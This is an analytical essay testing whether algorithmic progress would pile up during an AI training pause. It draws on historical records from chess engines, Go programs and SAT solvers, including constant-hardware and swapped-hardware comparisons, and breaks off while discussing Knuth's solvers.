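# Does withheld algorithmic progress accumulate? Evidence from solvers, chess engines and factoring records

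## What the software overhang claim says, and how old records can test it

An AI pause is a halt to training the most powerful AI systems, whether a government orders it or the developers agree to it. A training run is the full computation in which a system learns from data, and the largest runs occupy whole data centres. Proposals for a pause usually target these large runs, which are expensive and comparatively easy to monitor.

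Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of computing because the method or the program improved. It is harder to halt, since a ban on large runs does not obviously stop people from finding more efficient ways to train a model. Some critics of a pause therefore expect it to backfire by creating a software overhang, a stock of algorithmic gains that accumulates while large-scale use has stopped and that developers could apply at once when it resumes. They expect the first large run after the pause to deliver all these gains together.

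Nobody has paused AI for long enough to test this claim, but other fields have decades of dated measurements of both programs and machines. These fields include chess engines, SAT solvers (programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula), optimisation solvers (programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints) and the factoring of large numbers into primes. A few other technologies provide examples of real halts, caused by war or law.

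### The argument in steps

Written out, the claim needs five things to happen.

1. Large training runs stop.
2. Research on algorithms continues at something like its earlier speed.
3. Developers cannot use the results at full scale, so the results accumulate.
4. The pause ends, and ends suddenly.
5. Developers apply everything at once, and capability jumps to roughly where it would have been anyway.

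*Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate over pausing AI, gives the plainest version of the overhang claim. It says a six-month pause might slow algorithmic progress "very slightly", because researchers would have fewer big systems on which to try ideas, but would not slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, progress would come in "one giant jump". The essay calls this compute overhang, and the accumulation it describes is mainly of hardware. The software version of the claim depends on the essay's premise that algorithmic progress would barely slow. The jump matters because gradual progress lets developers find faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argues for gradual change, because it gives people and institutions time to adapt.

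The worry continued after that debate ended. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI and resuming "in a worse position later on" looks like a blunder. He treats "pacing", which means choosing a speed instead of stopping, as a different proposal.

Each step can fail. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes the assumption that everything except the large runs would carry on as before. It argues that a pause would also reduce investment in research and hardware, and that fewer people would enter the field, so less progress would accumulate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a related assumption in their forecasting model, that spending on computing contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in spending also slows that progress.

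The last part of the claim, that rapid progress follows a pause, is also doubtful. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely course of AI, makes this depend on two conditions. Someone must suddenly reverse or evade the restriction, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been. The paper describes two extreme models of catching up. In one, an underlying curve of possible progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers jump to it when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from the old level, so a pause of length *t* delays everything by *t*. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't say where. It gives one reason to doubt a full catch-up, which is that developers learn by doing. A very large training run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size the year before. Revenue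 from earlier models also pays for later ones, and a pause cuts off that revenue.

### Two senses of hardware overhang

The word "overhang" comes from an older argument about hardware being ready before software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk by Sandberg and Carl Shulman about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. If human-level AI is delayed by a lack of hardware, the first such system will take nearly all the computing its builders can afford, leaving little for further copies. If it is delayed by a missing algorithmic insight instead, hardware will keep improving past the level required, and the builders will be able to run many copies, or much faster ones, as soon as the insight arrives. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that a late breakthrough would be abrupt.

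Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the same thought in terms of years. In a passage quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), he says that every year without the algorithm adds to the surplus, so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* and the LessWrong entry *Computing overhang* define their terms in roughly the same way. In all of these accounts, the computing goes unused because nobody has written the program, not because of a pause.

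In the debate over pausing AI, the phrase took on its other meaning, the computing power that builds up while a rule keeps developers from using it. *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition, the amount by which leading developers could quickly scale up "if they wanted to and were allowed to". Authors do not always make clear which sense they intend. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of the OpenAI text, lists "less of a compute overhang" among the benefits of reaching advanced AI soon, which fits the 2010 argument better than the later one. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment with chess programs, uses "hardware overhang" and "software overhang" for what looks like the same gap. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that its author's friends gave several different definitions when asked, and recommends defining the term at every use.

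Hardware overhang can be defined as computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for a task, either because of a pause or because the software cannot exploit it. Software overhang is a separate stock of unused better methods. A pause could build up either or both, and a jump at the end would look much the same from outside.

### Effective compute and the size of a stored gain

To compare the two stocks they need a common unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the usual one:

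effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical computing

Physical computing is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If a new method reaches the same capability as the old one with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and an unchanged budget achieves what used to take three times as many operations.

In an invented example, the largest training run uses one unit of computing and efficiency starts at 1. Each year, efficiency triples and the size of the largest run quadruples, so after two undisturbed years effective compute is 9 × 16 = 144. Suppose instead that all training stops for those two years, while research continues at full speed and nobody adds hardware. The first run afterwards still uses one unit, but with nine times the efficiency, so effective compute jumps from 1 to 9. That factor of nine is the software overhang. The first run would reach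 the old trend of 144 only if sixteen times as much hardware were also available.

The real rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Over a two-year pause, those limits would compound to a stored gain of between 4-fold and 2,500-fold. Epoch AI also warns that much of the measured gain may come from better data or from scaling up a few older innovations, and that gains from scaling might not continue once scaling stopped.

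Under a cap on the size of training runs, unlike a total halt, developers can use each new method straight away. If they may still train at one unit, their models climb visibly from 1 to 9 during the pause, and only the increase in hardware can cause a jump when the cap is lifted. A cap far below the old maximum can still keep this progress out of the records for a while. At a tenth of the old size, with efficiency tripling yearly, the permitted models take about 2.1 years to match the best model from before the pause. If the cap were lifted before then, all the gains from better methods would appear in a single new record.

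The other exception is a scale-dependent improvement, a gain that is small at low computing budgets and grows with the budget. Write *A*(*C*) for the efficiency of current methods in a run of size *C*. Lifting a cap from *C*₀ to *C*₁ then multiplies effective compute by

(*C*₁ / *C*₀) × (*A*(*C*₁) / *A*(*C*₀)).

The left-hand ratio is the gain from hardware, and the right-hand ratio is the gain from software that the cap kept out of use. The software ratio exceeds 1 only if the methods work better at scale. Epoch AI discusses an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so lifting a cap from the smaller size to the larger would bring a factor of 30 from hardware and roughly another 4 from software. But somebody would have to discover the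 Transformer while working under the cap, where its advantage is hardest to see.

### Research, large-scale use and release

So the size of any overhang depends heavily on what the pause withholds.

A policy to slow AI may limit research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies move computing from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety work, with an independent auditor checking the figures. To the extent that research slows, developers make fewer discoveries and have fewer to store.

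Or it may withhold large-scale use and leave research alone, which is the case the overhang argument is about. A ban on training runs above a threshold is the standard example. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a newer one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggests that developers commit, for the time being, not to cross common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A compute cap still lets developers use better algorithms to improve text prediction, whereas a perplexity limit blocks improvement beyond a set level, however it is achieved. If research continued, a perplexity limit would probably leave more algorithmic progress unused than a compute cap would, although developers could still use that progress to make permitted models cheaper or to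 make advances outside the initial phase of training.

The remaining possibility is that only publication or release is withheld. A developer may train a system, learn from it and keep it in-house. AI Impacts notes that a halt to deployment alone still lets developers learn how to build stronger models, to the extent that they learn from training. Progress continues but the public learns of it later, so outsiders see a jump on the day of release where the developer saw steady progress. Old records can mislead in the same way, because their dates are usually announcement dates.

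### Three tests on old records

AI Impacts doubts that any great historical analogue exists. An analogue would need something like training compute that grew steadily until an outside cause, rather than technical difficulty, paused it. Chess engines and solvers do not meet that standard, since their developers could buy faster machines all along. We can still use their records to test parts of the argument separately.

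A constant-hardware comparison runs programs from different years on the same machine and the same problems, so that any difference comes from the software. If the newer programs do no better, all of the field's progress came from hardware, and there were no algorithmic gains to accumulate. If they do better, algorithmic gains exist, but this doesn't show that anyone would have found them during a pause, because programmers developed the later programs on later machines. They may also have tuned those programs to the kind of machine used in the test.

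For that reason it also helps to run a swapped comparison, with new software on old machines and old software on new ones. Suppose an old program on an old machine solves one problem an hour, the new program on the old machine solves 10, and the old program on a new machine solves 20. If software and hardware contributed independently, the new program on the new machine should solve 200. If it solves 2,000, the extra factor of ten appears only when the new program runs on the new machine.

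If a new program keeps its whole lead on the old machine, the improvements behind that lead never needed newer hardware and could in principle have accumulated while hardware stood still. If the lead shrinks or disappears, much of the software progress consisted of learning to use bigger machines, and withholding those machines would probably have held back the software too. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives an example of the first result. A modern chess program, slowed to the speed of a 1994 desktop computer, reached the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. The experiment simulated the slow processor but kept memory at a constant size, so it may overstate how well the new program would have played on the old machine.

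The remaining test uses a record series, a dated list of successive best results on a task, achieved with whatever hardware and budget the record-setters had. It compares the first record after a gap with the trend before the gap.

If the new record lies below the trend, the field lost at least part of the missing progress or never made it. If the field resumes at its old level and rate, it accumulated nothing. A record on the trend suggests full catch-up growth, which is faster-than-usual progress back towards the earlier path. In that case something did accumulate, though the series alone doesn't show whether it was software or hardware.

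A record above the trend is harder to explain as stored progress, because a pause cannot store more than uninterrupted work would have produced, unless the pause itself speeds up research. AI Impacts considers whether developers without large runs would move their staff to algorithms and make faster progress there, but is sceptical. One reason for scepticism, from Sandberg's post, is that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching for ten, since ideas and experiments have to follow one another. Extra money or an unrelated invention would usually be a better explanation for such a record.

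### Counting a jump in years

"Above" and "below" need a scale. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the last record was *y*₀ in year *t*₀, the new one is *y*₁ in year *t*₁, and the earlier trend was *r* units a year, the discontinuity is

*D* = (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / *r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀).

In the worked example, a quantity rising by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years and classes those of a hundred years or more as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it meaningful. The 2020 update of AI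 Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counted ten events with a robust jump of more than a century in at least one measure, and 53 with smaller or less robust jumps. We can infer little from those counts about how common jumps are, because the investigators looked for technologies that people already suspected of having one.

Because the formula subtracts the length of the gap, *D* is zero if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress in a day. A complete catch-up, which is what critics of a pause fear, therefore does not count as a discontinuity, and a search for discontinuities alone would miss it. Keeping the negative values solves this. In the invented example above, effective compute grew twelvefold a year before the halt, so a ninefold jump is worth 0.88 years of progress. After a two-year gap, *D* is about −1.1, which means that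 stored software recovered less than half of the lost time. With the hardware factor included, the jump is 144-fold and *D* is exactly zero.

The figure is more sensitive to errors in the fitted rate when gaps are long. If the true rate was 20% higher than the rate fitted to the early records, then after ten years a field exactly on its true path will seem two years ahead of the fitted trend.

Even a well-measured jump can have causes other than stored software. The size of the largest ship can jump because an owner decides to pay for a much bigger one, and a computing record can jump because a better-funded team attempts it. New hardware can also cause a jump, as can a change of test machine. If the people who keep a table of solving times replace their computer between editions, the programs appear to speed up. A jump is good evidence of stored software only where someone has run the old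 and new programs on the same machine, or where the record-setters reported how much computing they used and that amount cannot explain the difference.

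## Chess engines: new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones

Chess offers the fullest set of comparisons. Testers have published ratings of engines (chess-playing programs) since the 1980s, many old versions still run, and a few people have tried running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones.

### Ratings, positions and search

Testers measure engines by Elo rating, a number calculated from game results. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2025) explains that a higher rating means a better chance of winning. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* gives the usual formula, in which *d* is a player's rating lead and a draw counts as half a win:

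expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who share opponents. So a rating of 3,000 on one computer list need not represent the same strength as 3,000 on another list or on the scale used for human players.

An engine chooses a move by searching a rapidly branching tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. An evaluation function scores the positions at the tips of the tree, and the engine works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side chooses its best move. Each position in the tree is a node, and speed is usually measured in nodes per second. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading open-source engine, warns in its documentation that this number is useful only within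 one version. The same version plays better with more nodes per second, but a new version may search fewer nodes and still be stronger.

Much of the software progress came from searching fewer branches. In *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 forum debate among chess programmers, one contributor put the effective number of branches per move at 40 for a full search and 6 with alpha-beta pruning, which drops lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Later techniques lowered it to 4 in the early 1990s and 2 by 2008. For a search 20 half-moves deep, going from 4 to 2 cuts the work by a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰, or about a million. Another contributor, Uri Blass, objected that an engine that prunes more also plays worse at a given depth, so the factor of a million overstates the gain. Comparing engines by their results in games avoids this problem.

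### A 2016 engine at 1990s speeds

Hippke ran the experiment behind *Measuring hardware overhang* with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. He simulated older computers by limiting how many nodes the engine could search in a game, then had it play 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. He used published benchmarks to convert nodes into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when a processor of that speed went on sale. He put the error in computing power at perhaps 20% and certainly under 50%, and the error in dates at up to two years.

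At 2019 computing speeds and tournament settings, Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. At 1997 speeds, which Hippke equated with a 300 MHz Pentium II, it rated about 3,000. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994, which runs at about 70 MIPS. Deep Blue had used 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov. Hippke concluded that better algorithms were worth slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing, at most. Their advantage was smaller on the very slowest machines.

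He redid the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), replacing the MIPS conversion with the engine's own measured speed on old processors. He started from a rating of 3,302 on CCRL, a volunteer rating list for engines, at about 17.5 million nodes per move. He then had the engine play copies of itself with half the thinking time, halving the time twelve times in all. These are selected steps from his results, with the average loss worked out for each stretch.

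| Nodes per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 76 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 131 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 271 |

This version moved the date for a Kasparov-level desktop computer from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary engines on ordinary PCs reached that level around 2006, so the gap was again about ten years.

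The exact year is uncertain, and Hippke's own figures would allow an earlier one. He lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes per second. In the 22.5 seconds per move that he starts from, it would search about 140,000 nodes, which corresponds to a rating near 2,980 in the table. Serious tournaments allow more time. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019), from the Swedish association that ran the longest series of engine ratings, specifies 40 moves in two hours, or three minutes per move. With that much time, the same Pentium would reach about 3,200. But Hippke had to recompile Stockfish for the oldest processors, and a rating earned against computers may not hold against Kasparov.

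None of these corrections looks big enough to change the main result, which is that a large part of what programmers learned between the mid-1990s and 2016 works on a mid-1990s computer.

### Old engines on new machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment that ran old chess programs on new computers. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The rating lists can separate hardware from software, but they can't isolate the third factor.

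Christiano proposed a pair of matches. In one, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester measures how little computing the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computing the old engine needs to keep up. If the engines' computing needs differed by a factor of, say, 100 in the first match and 10,000 in the second, the gap between those factors would be due to adaptation. Christiano added that the figure from the old hardware will understate what was possible, to the extent that programmers have stopped working on small machines.

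Hippke took this up in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but the old versions did not work with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6 instead. He was on holiday without a good computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. From the ratings, he had expected about one draw in 2,199 games. A score of zero sets no upper limit on the gap in playing strength, so the match could not show how large the gap was.

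Hippke could measure only a shorter interval. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, a good desktop processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Better software therefore contributed more than faster hardware, though he tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

Other tests with the old program on the faster machine point the same way. Silver (2014) ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core desktop. He had found that Komodo ran about 50 times slower on the phone. The phone won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Six games is a very small sample (Silver had to enter each move by hand), and some readers doubted that a 2006 program could make full use of a 2014 processor.

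In an October forum argument, *The future of computer chess*, Czub (2025) proposed a strict criterion, arguing that a new program's advantage may be hardware progress if the program doesn't fit into the 64 kilobytes of an old chess computer. An opponent cited a test with a larger handicap, in which an April 2020 version of Stockfish played Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, on the same machine. Fruit had a thousand times as much thinking time and still lost heavily.

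Nobody seems to have run both of Christiano's matches with the same two engines, but Hippke's numbers allow a rough estimate for the one on old hardware. He rates Rebel 6 at 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 reaches 2,439 with about 17,000 nodes a move, and that Pentium should allow about 1.3 million at three minutes a move. Stockfish 8 would therefore need about 1/80 of the Pentium's computing to match Rebel 6. The two ratings may come from scales that don't line up, and an error of up to 200 points could put the fraction anywhere between about 1/50 and 1/160.

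An eightyfold gain over the roughly 20 years between these programs is about 25% a year. The Stockfish 3 comparison gives 54% a year, and the Fruit test at least 58%. These rates cover different periods, and more people may have been working on engines in the later ones. Still, the pattern is consistent with much of software progress coming from scale-dependent improvements, which do little for a program that can search only a few moves ahead.

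Programmers disagree about how to label this part. In the 2008 debate, one argued that certain pruning tricks help only in a deep search, and that a time traveller with modern knowledge would gain nothing that "waiting a couple of years" for faster computers wouldn't provide. The eightyfold estimate is evidence against this, because it equals more than six doublings, which is more than computers gain in a couple of years. Asked whether such gains belonged to hardware or software, michiguel answered "Neither!" and called the effect synergistic.

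In the 2025 thread, the sceptics said that large memories and sheer speed had made the new methods possible. The contributor who had cited the Fruit match replied that a single processor core had become less than ten times faster since 2005, and that a 2005 PC had plenty of memory for Stockfish. But he granted that faster hardware had "enabled" the progress by letting programmers play huge numbers of fast games to check whether each small change helped. This concession matters more for an AI pause than the argument about memory, because a swapped comparison includes the computing a program uses while playing but leaves out the computing used to improve it.

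### Splitting the gain between hardware and software

Hippke posted an often-repeated calculation in the comments under Christiano's question before he ran the later tests. Stockfish had gained 700 points in about eight years on constant hardware. A doubling of computing is worth about 70 points. Computing had grown 400-fold over the same period, "yielding +375 ELO". He rounded the resulting split to 70% software and 30% hardware.

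The hardware figure of 375 points doesn't follow from its inputs. A 400-fold increase is 8.64 doublings, which at 70 points each come to 605. To get 375, a doubling would have to be worth 43 points. The 400-fold increase is also far too high for a desktop computer over eight years, given that Hippke later found a factor of 8, or three doublings.

Hippke's later measurements need a correction too. With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points on Stockfish 13. The gap between them was 379 points on the CCRL list, or 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of one engine play each other and differences are larger. Hippke divided 189 by each of these gaps and concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of progress. But both gaps compare the engines on equal hardware, so they include only software progress, and the 189 points from hardware should be added to them to get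 total progress.

| Basis of the estimate | Hardware | Software | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate as written | 375 | 700 | 65% |
| 400-fold computing at 70 points a doubling | 605 | 700 | 54% |
| 8-fold computing at 70 points a doubling | 210 | 700 | 77% |
| Measured 8-fold gain, CCRL gap | 189 | 379 | 67% |
| Measured 8-fold gain, Stockfish team's gap | 189 | 631 | 77% |

Software probably supplied between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rating gain from 2013 to 2021. The split is similar when measured in doublings instead of points, with software worth five doublings (a factor of 32) and hardware three.

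The rating points gained from each doubling of speed shrink as engines get stronger, so no single figure holds over a longer period. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found a gain of about 200 points for each extra level of search in the 1970s, at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. Each level took about six times the speed, so a doubling was worth about 77 points. Above 2,000 the gains shrank. Blass wrote in 2026, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that a doubling used to bring about 70 points and now brings top engines almost none. Strong engines already find most of what matters in a position, and nearly perfect players mostly draw against each other.

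This also makes it hard to compare shares across studies. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49–94% of progress in chess, Go and three other fields to computing power, and finds that linear gains needed exponential growth in computing power. Only the bottom of that range is close to the results of the swapped comparisons. Part of the disagreement may come from the periods studied, since faster hardware added far more rating points when engines were weak. Part may come from whether studies count gains from software that only works on fast machines as software or hardware progress.

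### After Deep Blue

IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match. The Internet Chess Club (2025) puts its speed at 200 million positions a second. For years afterwards, hardly anyone built a purpose-made chess supercomputer, but desktop engines kept improving. This is the closest chess has come to a pause that affects only the largest systems.

The retirement had no visible effect on desktop progress. Grace finds that the top rating on the Swedish list rose fairly smoothly, by 50 points a year, from 1985 to 2007, both before and after the retirement. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, PC programs passed the top human rating in 2006. They reached that level in small, visible steps. The case resembles the earlier example of a cap on training runs.

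The parallel has weak points. Desktop programmers had never depended on Deep Blue's special chips, so its retirement didn't set them back, and their own computers kept getting faster. One reader of Silver's article also recalls a later chess machine, Hydra, that searched 40–50 million positions a second, so Deep Blue's retirement didn't leave PCs as the only competitors. A supercomputer running the best software of 2006 would presumably have played far better than both Deep Blue and the PCs, so there was an overhang, but it came from unused hardware.

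### The jump of 2008

The Swedish list has one conspicuous jump, at the end of 2008, when its top rating rose by about 300 points, or six years of ordinary progress in one year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts this as a four-year discontinuity and finds none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

Part of the jump came about because the testers had replaced a 1.2 GHz single-core computer with a 2.4 GHz quad-core one, and the average program gained 120 points. Hippke, answering a question about his graph, called the whole jump an artefact of that list and said that similar lists don't have it. Grace's evidence contradicts him, because the new engine Rybka 3 took the lead at the same moment, and two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped although their hardware had not changed.

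A small swapped comparison by the Swedish testers, which Blass quoted in the 2008 debate, supports her. Rybka 3 on the old machine beat one strong rival on the new machine 20–19 and drew 20–20 with another. The new software made up for the rivals having four times as many cores at twice the clock speed.

Subtracting the 120 points from hardware leaves about 180. At 50 points a year, that is a discontinuity of about two and a half years. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) attributes part of the leap to Larry Kaufman, who tuned the evaluation function by playing test games. Nobody had been holding Rybka's methods back, so one well-organised team can evidently produce a jump of this size without a pause beforehand.

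### AlphaZero and neural evaluation

Very large-scale computing returned to chess in 2017, when the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of specialised chips. The program learned by playing against itself and used a neural network instead of a hand-written evaluation function. In its first published match, it scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish 8 without losing a game, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

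AlphaZero's 100-point Elo lead over Stockfish 8 was a smaller jump than the publicity suggested. Stockfish's developers estimate that their engine gained about 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021, so 100 points is about fifteen months of progress, and Stockfish 8 was already a year old. The comparison is loose because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. It also provides little evidence about stored gains, since AlphaZero combined a new method with a huge amount of training compute.

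A later version of this idea needs less computing power and gives a cleaner test. On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish team added NNUE, a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network took over the scoring of positions and the search stayed the same. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had used the technique earlier. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the engine became about 100 Elo points stronger even though it examined half as many positions per second. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a gain of at least 80 points, and a 1,000-game test in the forum thread *SPCC* found a gain of 112 over Stockfish 11.

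At 80 points a year, these gains equal 12 to 17 months of progress. A contributor to the *SPCC* thread thought ordinary development would take about three years to catch up. By either estimate, this was a quick gain within a steady series of improvements. Some of it may well have been stored progress, because the method came from shogi and was available to chess programmers before they adopted it. But they were free to adopt it at any time, and the delay accumulated only about a year of improvement.

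Progress has continued at the same pace since then. Stockfish 17 was up to 46 points stronger than version 16, and users upgrading from version 14 could get analysis of the same quality at least six times faster. Version 17.1 gained up to 20 points over version 17. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, was up to 44 points stronger than version 18. The gains from version 16 to version 19 total about 136 points in roughly three years.

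The independent rating lists agree on the pace of improvement but not on the ratings themselves. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on one processor in February 2026. Tests of Stockfish 19 were just starting when *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) came out. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the opening position, the engine Reckless had a rating of 4,101 against Stockfish 18's 4,093, a difference within the margin of error. *Progress over the last 18 years* (2024) reports a gap of 950 points between Spike 1.1 and Stockfish 17 on CCRL's single-processor list. Software alone therefore added 53 points a year, about as much as hardware and software together had added before 2007.

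These programs run on modest machines, but developing them now takes much more computing power. The training data for Stockfish 18's network included more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in AlphaZero's style. For Stockfish 19, it included hundreds of billions. A comparison that holds playing hardware constant counts any gains from this extra computation as software progress.

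### Go

Programs for the board game Go improved much as chess programs did up to 2013, when Grace's data end. Doubling computing power added around 100 rating points, with diminishing returns. Zen, one of the best programs, improved by close to one dan (a step on the amateur ranking scale) a year from 2009.

Neural networks changed Go far more than chess. One commenter on Christiano's post describes KataGo, an open-source program that plays at a rank of 5 dan on a single processor core with only one simulated line of play per move. Older programs, he writes, can't reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. He argues that the underlying search methods are old and that hardware only later became fast enough to train the network. A 1990s processor might have been able to run a program of this kind, if its memory could hold the network, but nobody could have produced the network on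 1990s processors. If he is right, testing new Go programs on old machines would greatly overstate the software gains that had been available for those machines, because the test leaves out the hardware needed for training.

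## SAT solvers: twenty years of programs run on the same machines

The chess estimates had to combine several partial tests. For SAT solvers, one team has tested old and new programs on both old and new machines, covering all four combinations. Another has rerun thirty years of competition winners on a single type of machine.

### How a solver works

The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers read the formula as a set of clauses. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", and every clause must hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

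(*a* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)

Three variables allow only eight combinations, so a program could try them all. But each extra variable doubles the number, and the formulas engineers use to check chip designs can have millions of variables.

In the early 1990s most solvers used a method called DPLL, after the initials of its inventors. A DPLL program branches, meaning it tries a value for one variable and works out the consequences. Suppose it sets *a* to true. The second clause can then hold only if *b* is true. This step is called unit propagation, and it applies whenever every part of a clause but one is false, because the last part must then be true. With *a* and *b* both true, the third clause fails. This is a conflict, so the program goes back and sets *a* to false. The first clause then forces *c* to be true, and the formula holds whatever the value of *b*.

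Modern solvers also use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each conflict, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In the example, the new clause would just be "not *a*", which saves no work. But in a large formula, a conflict might appear after forty guesses when only three of them caused it. A DPLL program can run into that conflict repeatedly with different values for the other 37 variables, while a CDCL solver never repeats those three guesses together.

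CDCL solvers also restart from time to time. They drop all their guesses but keep the learned clauses, and begin again with variables involved in recent conflicts. Since learned clauses take up memory and slow down propagation, the solvers need rules for deleting them.

### Old and new solvers on two machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, borrowed their design from a thought experiment about integer programming. They took three solvers from 2003 (Forklift, siege_v3 and Jerusat) and three newer ones (Glucose from 2016, and CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 from 2019). They ran the solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory, and on a 2019 server with 2.6 GHz processors and 128 GB. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems from competitions held in 2009 and 2012.

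The table gives the average number of problems solved, with the range across the three solvers in brackets.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 2003 | 41 (38–43) | 91 (71–105) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 92 (72–105) | 186 (184–188) |

New solvers on a 1999 computer did about as well as old solvers on a 2019 computer. Glucose on the old computer and Forklift on the new one each solved 105 problems, so in that pairing thirteen years of software progress matched twenty years of hardware progress. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group solved, the old solvers on the new computer did better, 134 to 124.

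The left-hand column matters most for the overhang argument because it shows that the newer solvers more than doubled the number of problems solved on a computer built 17 to 20 years before them. Most of their gains did not depend on a 2019 processor, so in principle programmers could have accumulated them without any improvement in hardware.

We have a harder time telling whether the new solvers kept their whole lead. They solved 2.2 times as many problems as the old ones on the 1999 computer and 2.1 times as many on the 2019 computer, so by this ratio they seem to have kept nearly all of it. The 2019 ratio is probably too low, though, because between them they solved 198 of the 200 problems on that computer, and harder problems would probably have widened their lead. In absolute terms, they solved 51 more problems than the old solvers on the 1999 computer and 96 more on the 2019 one. Neither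 comparison measures speed, so we can't calculate a factor like the one Hippke found for chess.

Fichte and colleagues rejected the more recent competition problems because some were too large to transfer to the old machine and run there. New hardware should help most on those problems, so leaving them out probably makes the new solvers look better on the old machine. The problems they used instead were public before anyone wrote the newer solvers, so the developers of those solvers, unlike the 2003 developers, could have tuned their programs on them. The experiment also left out solvers that run on many processor cores at once, and extra cores account for much of the hardware progress since the mid-2000s.

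### Which gains the 1999 computer could use

The experiment also covered other solvers, including some by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. He wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same plain style, without hardware-specific tricks, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the method.

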